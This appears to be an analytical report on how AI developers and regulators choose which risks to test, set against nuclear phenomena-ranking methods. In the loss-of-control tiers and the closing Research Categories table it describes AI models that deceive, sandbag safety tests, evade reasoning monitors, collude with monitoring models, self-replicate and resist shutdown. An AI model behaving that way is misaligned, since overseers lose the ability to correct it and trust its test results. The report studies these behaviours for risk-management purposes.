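Outsiders get only a partial view of the company's search for risks. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on how it identified risks and what its tests found, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. But the reporting rules don't explicitly require a list of the risks the company considered and rejected, the part of a register that would best show whether the search was broad.

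### OpenAI's answer to the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it meets the code, and it also covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its definition of severe harm includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which starts at thousands of deaths.

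OpenAI bases its choice of risks on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and government agencies. It arrived at the same four categories that the code specifies. It may have searched thoroughly for a fifth and found none that qualified, but readers can't tell because it doesn't publish the candidates.

OpenAI sets three tiers for cyber offence and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In both sets, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. No tier covers nuclear or radiological weapons specifically. OpenAI's reasons are that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, that physical barriers such as access to fissile material are high, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

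The tiers for loss of control are newer, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it does the sustained work of an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control. The code calls for measurable tiers, but a Tier 3 model's ability to evade monitoring would make measurements of it untrustworthy. A developer would need to catch the problem at a lower tier, for instance by telling the model to evade its monitors and measuring how often it succeeds.

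Harmful manipulation has no tier table. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. There is a good case for this, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and platforms that a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. Still, the code requires tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than the public summary contains, but on the published evidence, the code has led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list but not yet to set a threshold for it.

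### How public institutes choose

Governments have different reasons for choosing a danger to test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence. AISI prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and those that the most advanced AI particularly worsens. It also considers whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver a solution. The last factor is unrelated to the size of the danger, but it makes sense for a public body that wants to avoid duplicating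 companies' work.

Within an area, AISI often works much as developers do. For cyber misuse, it starts from harmful scenarios that it identifies with security agencies. For autonomous systems, its researchers borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation. They use fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways that control over a system could break down. They then divide each dangerous ability into smaller ones and test those separately. This procedure produced a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. AISI can explain why each task is in the set by pointing to the sub-ability it covers.

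AISI's choice between areas is harder to follow. It publishes the general factors but not how it judged each area against them, or which areas it turned down. The agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science, and AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. However, in October 2026 it published studies on filtering the training data of protein models and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a ranked list of the attacks a government fears most would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't check the ranking.

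The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues note that the profile treats human behaviour, including misuse and unsafe repurposing, as an important source of risk. A tester who follows the profile has to consider how people will use a model as well as what the model can do.

As part of its selection procedure, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). The three can vary separately. A model's ability to write malware matters less on an isolated test network than when the model runs as an agent with internet access. The threat source also differs depending on whether a criminal directs the agent or it acts without instructions.

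The laboratory derives two kinds of limit from this analysis. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, and serves as an early warning. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where developers can deploy them as usual with continued monitoring. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing the red line calls for a halt to development, deployment or both.

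The laboratory tested 18 models available before 10 July 2025, and none crossed a red line. All were in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but only some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. Fourteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber capability. The two organisations use different criteria, but the Shanghai results offer no reassurance about the models of late 2026.

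Two of the results show the limits of the method. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to go further. High scores on knowledge and troubleshooting were hard to interpret without a clear account of who would use that ability and for what. This supports developers' practice of writing the threat model first. The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but assigned no zone because a single model's capability doesn't determine that risk.

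The lists of dangers overlap heavily, as the table shows.

| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code | AISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical harm | Yes | Yes, with radiological and nuclear | Yes, within dual-use science | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement only | Yes | Yes | AI research, deception and self-replication |
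| Other | None tracked | Whatever else the company's search finds | Criminal misuse, societal resilience | Collusion between agents |

The four organisations may agree on cyber and biological risks because these are the most serious dangers. But they also read each other's work and consult many of the same experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had compiled its list independently.

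### Scoring the companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

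The median score for risk identification was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they relied on fixed categories and had no defined process for noticing new risks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, triple the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 47% on risk identification. Companies can therefore improve their governance considerably by copying each other, but copying alone wouldn't give any of them a thorough search for risks.

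These percentages measure written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than a company's practice. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their criteria come from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with colleagues, so a company that rejects that framework could fairly dispute its score. The results also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's new governance document. The near-zero scores on unknown risks are harder to dismiss, since a company could easily write down a commitment to search for them.

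The law may discourage companies from writing down the risk models they examined but didn't prioritise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less. Requiring companies to publish these risk models would reduce that advantage, because an empty list would be embarrassing. Companies would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but a title and a sentence of explanation would often be enough to start a useful debate.

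### Guessed probabilities and quantitative modelling

Critics of registers doubt that a longer list leads to better choices. Someone has to assign a likelihood to every risk, and for events that have never happened, that number is largely a guess. A company can therefore rank a hundred risks in an order that its staff would change if they discussed it again.

Supporters of quantitative risk modelling reply that guesses improve when people break them into smaller pieces. Ziosi and colleagues describe a procedure by Murray and colleagues in which analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into a sequence of events, and estimate how often each event would occur without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes those numbers, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the procedure to nine models of cyber risk.

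For the ransomware row, suppose that without AI, ten groups each attack 20 firms a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim €200,000. The yearly loss is 10 × 20 × 0.04 × €200,000, or €1.6 million. With AI, each group might attack 50 firms and succeed 5% of the time, which raises the loss to €5 million, a marginal uplift of €3.4 million. These numbers are invented, like those in the register, but now a critic can challenge each one separately, and some of them can be measured.

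The calculation can also help to choose a test. If the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the yearly loss could range from €2 million to €10 million. If the other numbers are fairly certain, an experiment on how often AI-assisted attacks succeed would narrow the estimate most. The review also describes work in which Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottlenecks in an attack and estimate how much AI lowers the cost of getting past each one. This connects the developers' idea of a bottleneck capability to an estimate of harm.

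Estimating a risk by splitting it into parts works best for crimes that happen often, because police, insurers and security companies have records of them. It is much weaker for a pandemic that begins with an engineered virus, and weaker still for loss of control, which has no comparable historical data. Splitting the estimate doesn't help much if every part is a guess. Analysts also have to assume that a benchmark score is evidence of success in the real world, and researchers have made only limited progress in showing that it is. Some harms, such as discrimination, can't be estimated this way at all.

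### What remains unresolved in finding risks

Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in risk identification and deliberately propose no solutions. They class three of the five as cases where established risk management fits frontier AI poorly, so complying better with existing standards wouldn't be enough to solve them.

One of these three is that the standard techniques capture complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. Another is that unprecedented events are hard to anticipate from the available records, which describe only what has already happened. The third is that developers assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products and many people have started using it.

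The review treats the narrow focus on capabilities as a failure to apply existing guidance. That guidance tells companies to consider how people interact with a model and what tools and permissions it has, yet many safety frameworks concentrate on what the model can do and how it tends to behave. A company could correct this without new research by adding rows to its risk register for different kinds of access and testing the same model with and without an internet connection.

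There is less agreement on how to account for safeguards. A register normally records the existing controls on a risk and how well they work, because a well-controlled danger may need less attention. Engineers know how often a relief valve fails, but AI developers have far less experience with filters that block dangerous requests, and some AI controls have no sustained record of use. A company that ranks a risk lower because of its safeguards may therefore be relying on the least certain part of that risk's entry.

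Where records are missing, analysts usually turn to structured expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues accept that it may be necessary for rare and severe AI risks, but find that researchers have barely explored how to use it for frontier AI or how far to trust the results.

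## Phenomena ranking in nuclear safety

Since the late 1980s, nuclear engineers have used structured expert judgement to decide which parts of an accident a computer model must simulate accurately. They developed the method, called phenomena ranking, to support a change in the evidence that companies could give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to show that a reactor was safe.

### The 1988 rule

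A reactor's emergency core cooling system supplies water to the fuel if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Engineers can't test such a break on a working power station, so they calculate the result with computer programs called codes. One way to allow for errors in a code is to give it pessimistic assumptions. If the fuel stays within its limits even then, the real plant should be safe, but the calculation gives little idea of what would actually happen.

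In September 1988 the NRC revised its emergency cooling rule for light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. Companies could now choose a best-estimate code, meant to predict the most realistic outcome of an accident, if they also worked out the uncertainty in its results (Wilson and Boyack, 1998, *The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development*). In its guidance, the NRC asks for a high probability that the accident would not exceed the rule's limits.

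Suppose the limit on fuel temperature is 1,200°C and a code predicts a peak of 1,000°C. The plant passes if the prediction could be wrong by 150°C, but fails if it could be wrong by 250°C. The company therefore has to defend its estimate of the error as carefully as the prediction itself.

This takes a lot of work, because a code contains separate formulas for boiling, friction, the flow of steam and many other processes, and each adds some error. A formula that fits a small experiment may not hold in a full-size plant. The NRC and its contractors developed a method called "code scaling, applicability and uncertainty" to deal with these problems and show that the best-estimate approach was feasible. Phenomena ranking, the method's third step, let engineers concentrate on the processes with the most influence on the result and treat the rest more roughly.

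Engineers soon tried ranking on other kinds of reactor. In *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues consider a production reactor, the type that made material for nuclear weapons, during an accident in which a pipe breaks completely and coolant escapes from both ends. They argue that the NRC's method works equally well for designs other than commercial power reactors. By 1998 there were enough ranking tables for Wilson and Boyack to analyse them and draw lessons for later panels, which could match their effort to the importance of each phenomenon.

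The NRC's contractors designed ranking to support a calculation, so analysts start with a given accident and identify what a computer code must represent to predict the outcome. Ranking was not originally meant to discover accidents that nobody had considered.

### Defining the task: steps 1 to 5

A 2005 law required the NRC and the Department of Energy to develop a joint licensing strategy for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a high-temperature reactor that would make both electricity and hydrogen. The NRC convened five expert panels, one each on accidents and thermal fluids (the movement of heat and gas through the reactor), the escape of radioactive material, metals, graphite, and the hydrogen plant. The accident panel, which met in 2007, followed the NRC's standard nine-step procedure.

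Step 1 is to state the issue. The NRC expected licence applications and wanted to know which phenomena would matter when it predicted the outcome of an accident, and how well existing data and methods could describe them.

In step 2, the panel set its objectives, which were to identify the phenomena relevant to safety, choose criteria for judging them, rank their importance, rate the state of knowledge about them, and create a reference database for later NRC reviews.

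Step 3 defines the hardware and the accident scenarios. Defining the hardware was difficult because the Department of Energy had not yet chosen between two designs. One had a core of hexagonal graphite blocks about 80 centimetres long, with fuel in holes drilled through them. The other had a core made of a bed of spheres the size of billiard balls, each of which would pass through the reactor six to ten times. Helium would cool both. The panel considered features common to both designs where it could, and otherwise ranked phenomena for one design or the other.

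Most of the scenarios began with a loss of forced circulation, in which the machinery stops pushing helium through the core. If the helium stays under pressure, it is dense enough to keep circulating by itself. The fuel remains well within its limits, but the rising gas carries heat to the top of the reactor vessel, which may get too hot. If the helium escapes through a break, the remaining gas is too thin to carry much heat, so most of the heat travels outwards through the graphite. The fuel temperature then peaks about two days into the accident, slightly below its limit. In a worse version, air enters through the break and reacts with the hot graphite, which could weaken the structure that holds up the core.

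The panel also considered a failure to shut down the chain reaction, leaks of water or steam into the core, and accidents involving the hydrogen plant. That plant was almost entirely undefined, so the panel made up one example, in which a heat exchanger breaks and molten salt from the connecting loop flows into the reactor. The panel also examined normal operation, because the reactor's condition beforehand affects how an accident develops.

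Plants must cope with a design-basis accident using only safety-grade equipment. Such an accident typically has a frequency between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years of operation at one plant. Rarer accidents usually need analysis down to a frequency of about once in two million years. Classifying events wasn't the panel's job, but an accident's expected frequency influenced some of the panel's importance ranks, so a high rank can reflect likelihood as well as physical effect.

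In step 4 the panel chose its evaluation criteria, or figures of merit. The top-level criterion was the radiation that leaves the building or reaches the site boundary. Next came the dose to workers, then the fraction of fuel that fails during the accident, then engineering measures such as the time fuel spends above a critical temperature and the temperature of the concrete around the reactor. The lower criteria make judgements easier, because a specialist in gas flow can say whether a phenomenon heats the fuel but would find it much harder to say how it changes the dose at the site boundary.

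Step 5 is to gather existing knowledge. The panel reviewed design information, the NRC's assessment of a similar reactor in the 1980s, international reports, and operating records from Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and two German reactors. The records included failures that would be hard to imagine in advance. At Fort St. Vrain, water had repeatedly leaked into the reactor. The resulting rust and moisture reached the machinery that lowered the control rods, and the rods failed to drop when they should have. The plant's backup shutdown system used balls containing boron. Water leached boric acid out of them, the acid crystallized, and during a test some of the balls stuck together instead of falling into the core.

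### Listing and scoring: steps 6 to 9

Step 6 produces the list of phenomena. The panel drew up a master chart with a row for each phenomenon and a column for each type of accident, and marked the accidents to which each phenomenon was particularly relevant. It grouped the rows by safety function: cooling the core, controlling the chain reaction, and preventing chemical damage and the escape of radioactivity.

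The list grew as the panel worked. At its second meeting, the panel considered new items such as heat radiating to the top of the vessel and changes in gas flow caused by irradiated graphite. It also restored items that members had discussed at the first meeting but left off the original chart, such as bridging, in which fuel balls jam together and leave a gap in the bed.

To avoid ranking the same phenomenon repeatedly, the panel made one general table covering every loss of forced circulation. It made separate tables for what changed when pressure stayed high, when it fell, and when air entered. An analyst studying an accident with air in the core would read the general, low-pressure and air tables together.

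In steps 7 and 8, the panellists ranked the importance of each phenomenon and the state of knowledge about it. The NRC supplied these definitions:

| Rank | Importance | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|
| High | Controlling influence on the primary evaluation criterion | Known: approximately 70–100% of complete knowledge and understanding |
| Medium | Moderate influence on the primary evaluation criterion | Partially known: 30–70% |
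| Low | Small influence on the primary evaluation criterion | Unknown: 0–30% |

A phenomenon's importance depends on the scenario. After the helium has escaped, how well the core conducts heat strongly affects fuel temperature, because heat then leaves the fuel mainly by conduction. In an accident where the helium stays under pressure, conduction has little effect on that temperature, so a single importance rank for conduction would be wrong in one of the two cases.

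Step 9 is documentation. The panel published its collective ranks with reasons, marked close decisions with an asterisk, and included the panellists' individual tables in an appendix. Panellists usually filled in these tables before the discussion, and some changed their ranks afterwards.

The documentation also explains why the panel left water and steam leaks out of the collective ranking. The panel judged that the designs it was considering carried little risk of a large leak during operation, because they had no high-pressure steam generator connected directly to the reactor. However, the report notes that nearly every reactor of this family had experienced significant water leaks, and it keeps the individual rankings that some panellists had already made. Anyone who doubts the decision, or chooses a design with a steam generator, can start from those rankings.

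### Which phenomena come first

The NRC gives priority to phenomena of high importance for which the knowledge level is low or medium. The accident panel highlighted eight:

| Phenomenon | Conditions | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant that bypasses the core | Normal operation | Leaves less gas to cool the fuel |
| Distribution of power and neutrons in the core | Normal operation | Engineers had little experience with tall, ring-shaped cores and had mispredicted fuel temperatures in a German reactor |
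| Gas flow in the chamber below the core | Normal operation | Jets of gas at different temperatures can damage structures and the turbine |
| Effect of temperature on the chain reaction in fuel containing much plutonium | Normal operation and accidents | Few measurements exist for such cores |
| Release and movement of radioactive silver | Normal operation | Silver escapes through intact fuel coatings by an unknown mechanism and could expose maintenance workers |
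| Ability of the vessel and cooling panels to radiate heat | Loss of forced circulation | Radiation removes about 80–90% of the heat, and ageing may change the surfaces |
| Air circulation and heat transfer around the vessel | Loss of forced circulation | Helps determine how hot the upper part of the reactor cavity becomes |
| Heating of the upper vessel | Loss of forced circulation with pressure maintained | Hot helium rises to the top of the vessel |

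Five of the eight arise in normal operation, so a search for dramatic accidents might have missed them. Silver, for example, is mainly a danger to people who service the turbine, and the panel included it because worker dose was one of its criteria.

The priority rule alone doesn't narrow the choice very much. The table for normal operation contains 26 phenomena, distributed as follows:

| Importance | High knowledge | Medium knowledge | Low knowledge |
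|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule selects the 14 phenomena with high importance and medium or low knowledge, which are more than half of the total. One of them, the formulas for heat transfer to the gas, qualifies only for the pebble-bed design, because knowledge was high for the other design. The panel ranked only one phenomenon in this table as low in importance, presumably because clearly irrelevant phenomena were never included.

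The report's conclusions use a narrower rule. The main candidates for further work are phenomena with high importance and low knowledge. Phenomena ranked medium on one of the two are also included where there is a reason to add them. This cuts the list from 14 phenomena to seven.

Some judgement remains even after the phenomena are scored. The panel ranked models of fuel performance as highly important and poorly understood but left them out of the eight phenomena it highlighted, possibly because an earlier NRC panel had already produced separate tables for the fuel. A funder who sorted the table by score would therefore get a somewhat different list from the panel's.

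### Core coolant bypass flow

The first entry in the table for normal operation is bypass flow. In a core made of blocks, helium should flow through the cooling holes in the fuel. Some slips through the gaps between the blocks instead and cools the fuel only indirectly. The gaps change with temperature and as radiation makes the graphite shrink and swell.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose helium would warm by 400°C on its way through the core if all of it passed the fuel. If 10% flows through the gaps and picks up no heat, the remaining 90% absorbs all the heat and warms by 400 ÷ 0.9, or about 444°C. If 20% flows through the gaps, the rest warms by 500°C. An engineer who doesn't know whether the bypass is 10% or 20% therefore can't predict the temperature of the gas next to the fuel to within 50°C. Measuring the outlet temperature after the two streams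 have mixed wouldn't help, because the cooler bypass gas brings the average rise back to 400°C in both cases. The calculation leaves out a lot, but the principle holds for both designs.

In its entry for bypass flow, the panel first describes the effect, which is that the flow determines how much cooling the core receives and so influences the maximum fuel temperature. The panel then lists two criteria, the time the fuel spends at high temperature and the fraction of it that fails. All seven panellists who ranked the phenomenon gave it high importance. The stated reason is that the flow varies as the gaps between blocks shift and that nobody can measure it.

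The panel recorded the level of knowledge as low, with an asterisk, although four of the seven individual votes were for medium. The reasons recorded for a low rank include that instruments are impractical in a pebble bed, models of the flow are poor, and the bypass varies along the height of the core. Among the more optimistic comments, one suggests that good instruments would justify a medium rank, another proposes a test during the reactor's first start-up, and a third calls existing knowledge adequate.

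The broad priority rule would put bypass flow on the list whether its rank was medium or low. A medium rank would have made it a secondary candidate under the narrower rule.

The panel also ranked the coolant's viscosity and its friction against the core as highly important in normal operation, because they too affect core temperature. But engineers know the properties of helium well and have standard formulas for its friction in a block-type core, so the panel ranked the knowledge level as high. The case for new experiments is therefore much weaker, even though an error here could also give a badly wrong fuel temperature.

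Once the helium has escaped in an accident, the amount that bypasses the fuel is insignificant. A researcher interested only in that accident could therefore give bypass flow a low priority without disputing the panel's rank for normal operation.

### A more detailed scoring system

A single knowledge level doesn't show whether a phenomenon lacks a theory that explains the data or data to test the theory. Nowlen and colleagues therefore asked their panel on fires in nuclear plants to score models and data separately, and to judge how easily researchers could get new data. The table summarizes their definitions.

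| Rating | Importance | Adequacy of models | Adequacy of existing data | Feasibility of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | First-order | A mature model adequately covers the full range of uses | Detailed data exist, or existing knowledge supports a highly reliable assessment | Existing facilities can readily produce the data |
| Medium | Secondary | A candidate model covers part of the range | Data exist but are dated, less detailed or of doubtful accuracy | Facilities need moderate extensions that are readily attainable |
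| Low | Negligible, with no need to model it | The form of the model is unknown or speculative | Data are absent or too coarse for even a moderately reliable assessment | Researchers would need significant new capabilities |
| Uncertain | Potentially important | The panel doesn't know the state of the models | Not used | Not used |

These definitions are easier to check than the NRC's percentages. If a panellist claims a mature model exists, a critic can ask which one and look at how it performs.

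Panellists can rate a phenomenon's importance as "uncertain" instead of guessing. This rating calls for researchers to explore the phenomenon through experiments or a sensitivity study, in which they vary one input to a model and see how much the result changes, and then revise the table. In the scenario of a burning cabinet in a control room, for example, the room had an open-grate plastic ceiling below the real one. Panellists thought it might hold back the smoke and force operators out earlier, but they didn't know whether this was likely. A medium rank would have wrongly implied that they thought the effect was moderate.

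When a panel rates models, "low" means that the field has no established model, and "uncertain" means that the panel doesn't know what models the field has. The easiest next step after an uncertain rating is to ask someone else or search the literature.

Assessing models and experiments separately proved useful for sprinklers. Panellists rated several questions about sprinklers as highly important and poorly understood, including how pipes and cables in the way affect the spray and whether a high flow of water can put out a very large pool of burning oil. They thought researchers could readily study all of these by experiment, but that a model to predict the results directly would be very difficult to build because existing models of how water droplets interact with a fire were fairly primitive. A research manager could reasonably fund the experiments and postpone the model, an option that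 would not have been clear from a single low score for knowledge.

The fire panel covered four scenarios, two of which had three variants each. Some variants differed only in the figure of merit. For the same high-pressure oil fire in a turbine building, the panel considered in one variant whether heat or smoke would pass through a hole and damage equipment in the control room, and in another whether the building's steel supports would collapse. Smoke is a central concern in the first variant, but heat on the steel matters most in the second, so the panel could not use the same importance ranking for both.

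The panel's rankings for this fire also show how much an importance rank can depend on an earlier judgement. The panel concluded that the installed sprinklers would be ineffective against the spraying oil, so it gave low importance to everything about sprinkler activation and performance. That conclusion may well be right, but if it is wrong, several phenomena have the wrong rank for the same reason, and a reader would have to find that assumption to correct them.

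The important but poorly understood phenomena, which the panel called "Level 1", included the sprinkler questions and the rates at which burning cables and electronics produce soot, carbon monoxide and acid gases. Researchers had tested the basic formulas on other materials, but did not know enough to apply them confidently to cables and electronics. The NRC published the full report in 2008.

### From the ranking to a validated code

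After a panel finishes its table, researchers still have to collect the missing data and check that the codes can reproduce them before the exercise can make a reactor safer. For the eight phenomena in the 2007 case, the reactor's developers had already started some of this work. The panel noted that the South African pebble-bed project was running experiments on heat transfer and on gas flow near the walls of the core, where packing is looser and existing formulas were unreliable.

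Engineers test a simulation code by comparing it with experiments and with other codes. Agreement between two codes is weaker evidence, since both could contain the same wrong formula. Separate-effect tests, such as one on flow through a gap between graphite blocks, check one formula at a time, and integral effect tests check whether the formulas work together. If a code models each highly ranked phenomenon well in isolation but fails to reproduce an integral effect test, engineers have reason to suspect that the panel missed or underrated a phenomenon, and they can revise the ranking.

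The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes how companies should develop and assess such codes. In its notice issuing the guide, the NRC (2006) said evaluation models developed this way would provide a basis for estimating the uncertainty in predictions of accidents. An evaluation model here is the complete calculation a company uses to analyse an accident, including the codes and the assumptions that go into them. The NRC's standard plan for reviewing applications recommends approved models or codes for most of the events it covers.

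The NRC published separate instructions for the staff who review these calculations. Reviewers look for documents on the evaluation model, how the company identified the accident scenario, how it assessed the code, and the uncertainty. They do the same kind of review whether the company wants to change an existing licence or certify a new design. A good ranking table can't make up for a failed code assessment, because the reviewers examine both.

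A separate test determines whether a plant is safe enough. For emergency cooling, the company must show a high probability that the calculated accident stays within the rule's limits. A panel's ranks only help decide which errors the company must investigate before making that claim. An AI developer that adopted the ranking without the later steps would get a list of research priorities, but would still have to decide what evidence was good enough to release a model.

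### The case for phenomena ranking

A panel may give a phenomenon low priority because it hardly affects the outcome or because engineers already understand it. A ranking table is useful mainly because it records these reasons separately. A phenomenon that is unimportant in one scenario can be important in another, as heat conduction through the core is when the helium escapes. Knowledge that seemed secure can also become doubtful when the material or design changes. For example, the panel rated knowledge of graphite block stability as medium, partly because of experience from Fort St. Vrain, but noted that the new core would be longer and might behave differently. Recording both scores and the reasons for them lets later readers see which judgements a new design puts in doubt.

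The table also requires experts to record what they don't know while it can still affect the research budget. A high importance rank beside a low knowledge level gives funders a reason to pay for a measurement. Without the table, engineers who can't measure bypass flow might choose a plausible value, add a margin, and move on. That may be a sound decision for a particular calculation, but it gives nobody a reason to fund a measurement.

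The third advantage is that outsiders can challenge the result in detail. They can argue that a phenomenon is missing, that the panel used the wrong figure of merit, or that a particular experiment justifies a higher knowledge level. Because the 2007 report gives individual votes and reasons, critics can see how much support each rank had.

Such a record lets readers see the panel's mistakes and inconsistencies. The text of the 2007 report, for instance, describes knowledge of how well the reactor vessel radiates heat as low, but the table ranks it medium, with an asterisk. The reasons in the table explain the doubt. Engineers know the value fairly well for steel in service, which has a layer of oxide on its surface, but they know less about how dust, ageing and accident conditions would change it. The panel was especially worried that the oxide might not survive inside the vessel, where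 the helium is relatively pure. A reader who wants to settle the matter can therefore see the need to test oxidised vessel steel in relatively pure helium.

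## Should the state of knowledge be scored separately?

Reactor specialists who don't know how much helium bypasses the fuel can rate the phenomenon "high" for importance and "low" for knowledge in their ranking table. When AI developers don't know whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, they usually describe the doubt in the model's safety documents, or add safeguards as if it would. A research manager can sort a table by knowledge level and fund research on the least understood phenomena, which is much harder when the doubts are scattered through long documents.

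A separate score for the state of knowledge is useful if gaps in developers' knowledge should change the order in which they test for dangers, because without it they will test for the wrong danger first. It only adds paperwork if developers are already cautious enough about every danger they understand poorly.

### When the smaller danger deserves the test

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 10 units and eliminates a danger, and a perfect test would show whether the danger is real. Danger A would cause 100 units of harm, but specialists understand it well and put the probability that the model poses it at 0.02. Danger B would cause 60 units, but specialists know so little about it that they put the probability at 0.5.

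Without a test, the developer should accept danger A, because the expected harm is 2 and the precaution would mean a loss of 10. With a test, it takes the precaution only in the 2% of cases where the danger is real, so its expected loss falls to 0.2, a reduction of 1.8. For danger B, the expected harm is 30, so without a test the developer should take the precaution and lose 10. With a test, it takes the precaution only half the time, so its expected loss falls to 5, a reduction of 5. A developer that always tested for the most severe danger would choose A and get about a third of the benefit of testing for B.

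Expected harm already puts B first, by 30 to 2, but it can't replace a knowledge score. Danger C would also cause 60 units of harm, and specialists are 95% sure that it is real. Its expected harm of 57 would rank it above B, even though specialists are less uncertain about it.

| Danger | Harm | Probability | Expected harm with no precaution | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test | Value of the test |
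|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

C has the highest expected harm, but its test is the least valuable, because the developer should take the precaution anyway and the test would almost certainly confirm that decision.

In general, let *H* be the harm, *C* the cost of the precaution (smaller than *H*) and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Without a test, the expected loss is *C* or *pH*, whichever is smaller. With a perfect test it is *pC*, and the test is worth the difference. A test is worth most when *pH* equals *C*, because the developer then has no reason to prefer either choice. For danger B, this happens at a probability of one in six, where the test would be worth about 8.3. So the best danger to test for is the one where the answer is most likely to change the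 decision, which isn't always the one specialists understand least. A knowledge level is useful only when read together with the importance rank and the cost of the precaution.

A probability doesn't show how easily research could reduce our ignorance, although a statistician might call a separate score redundant because the probability already expresses that ignorance. A probability of 0.5 could mean that a week in the laboratory would settle the matter, or that nobody can think of an experiment that would. The example leaves out this difference because it assumes a perfect test for every danger. The panel on fires in nuclear plants accounted for it by rating both the existing data and how easily researchers could get more.

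### OpenAI's Research Categories

AI developers have a rough equivalent of "important but poorly understood". In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set up five Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its criteria for regular tracking.

| Research Category | Ability that worries OpenAI | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against a model that acts on its own, once the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
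| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Tests that overcome the behaviour, or a cautious upper bound on the result |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Conversion to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging safeguards | Safeguards that hold up against the ability, once the model is High or Critical in any tracked area |
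| Nuclear and radiological | Helping to create a radiological threat, or to develop or obtain a nuclear one, undetected | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability on this list. Some capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers. A ranking panel would record these reasons in different columns, because the first concerns the state of knowledge and the second concerns importance. Sandbagging, for example, could distort the result of every other test, so it might deserve a high importance rank even though it does no direct harm.

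The list also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ignorance. OpenAI considers the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication too immature for tracking, so they need more research. For nuclear weapons, much of the knowledge exists but is classified, so the sensible next step is to ask people with security clearances. In the fire panel's terms, replication would probably get a "low" for its models and nuclear weapons an "uncertain".

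OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for all five categories and to publish summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings periodically. The framework doesn't rank the five categories, so it gives no guidance on where to assign the next researcher.

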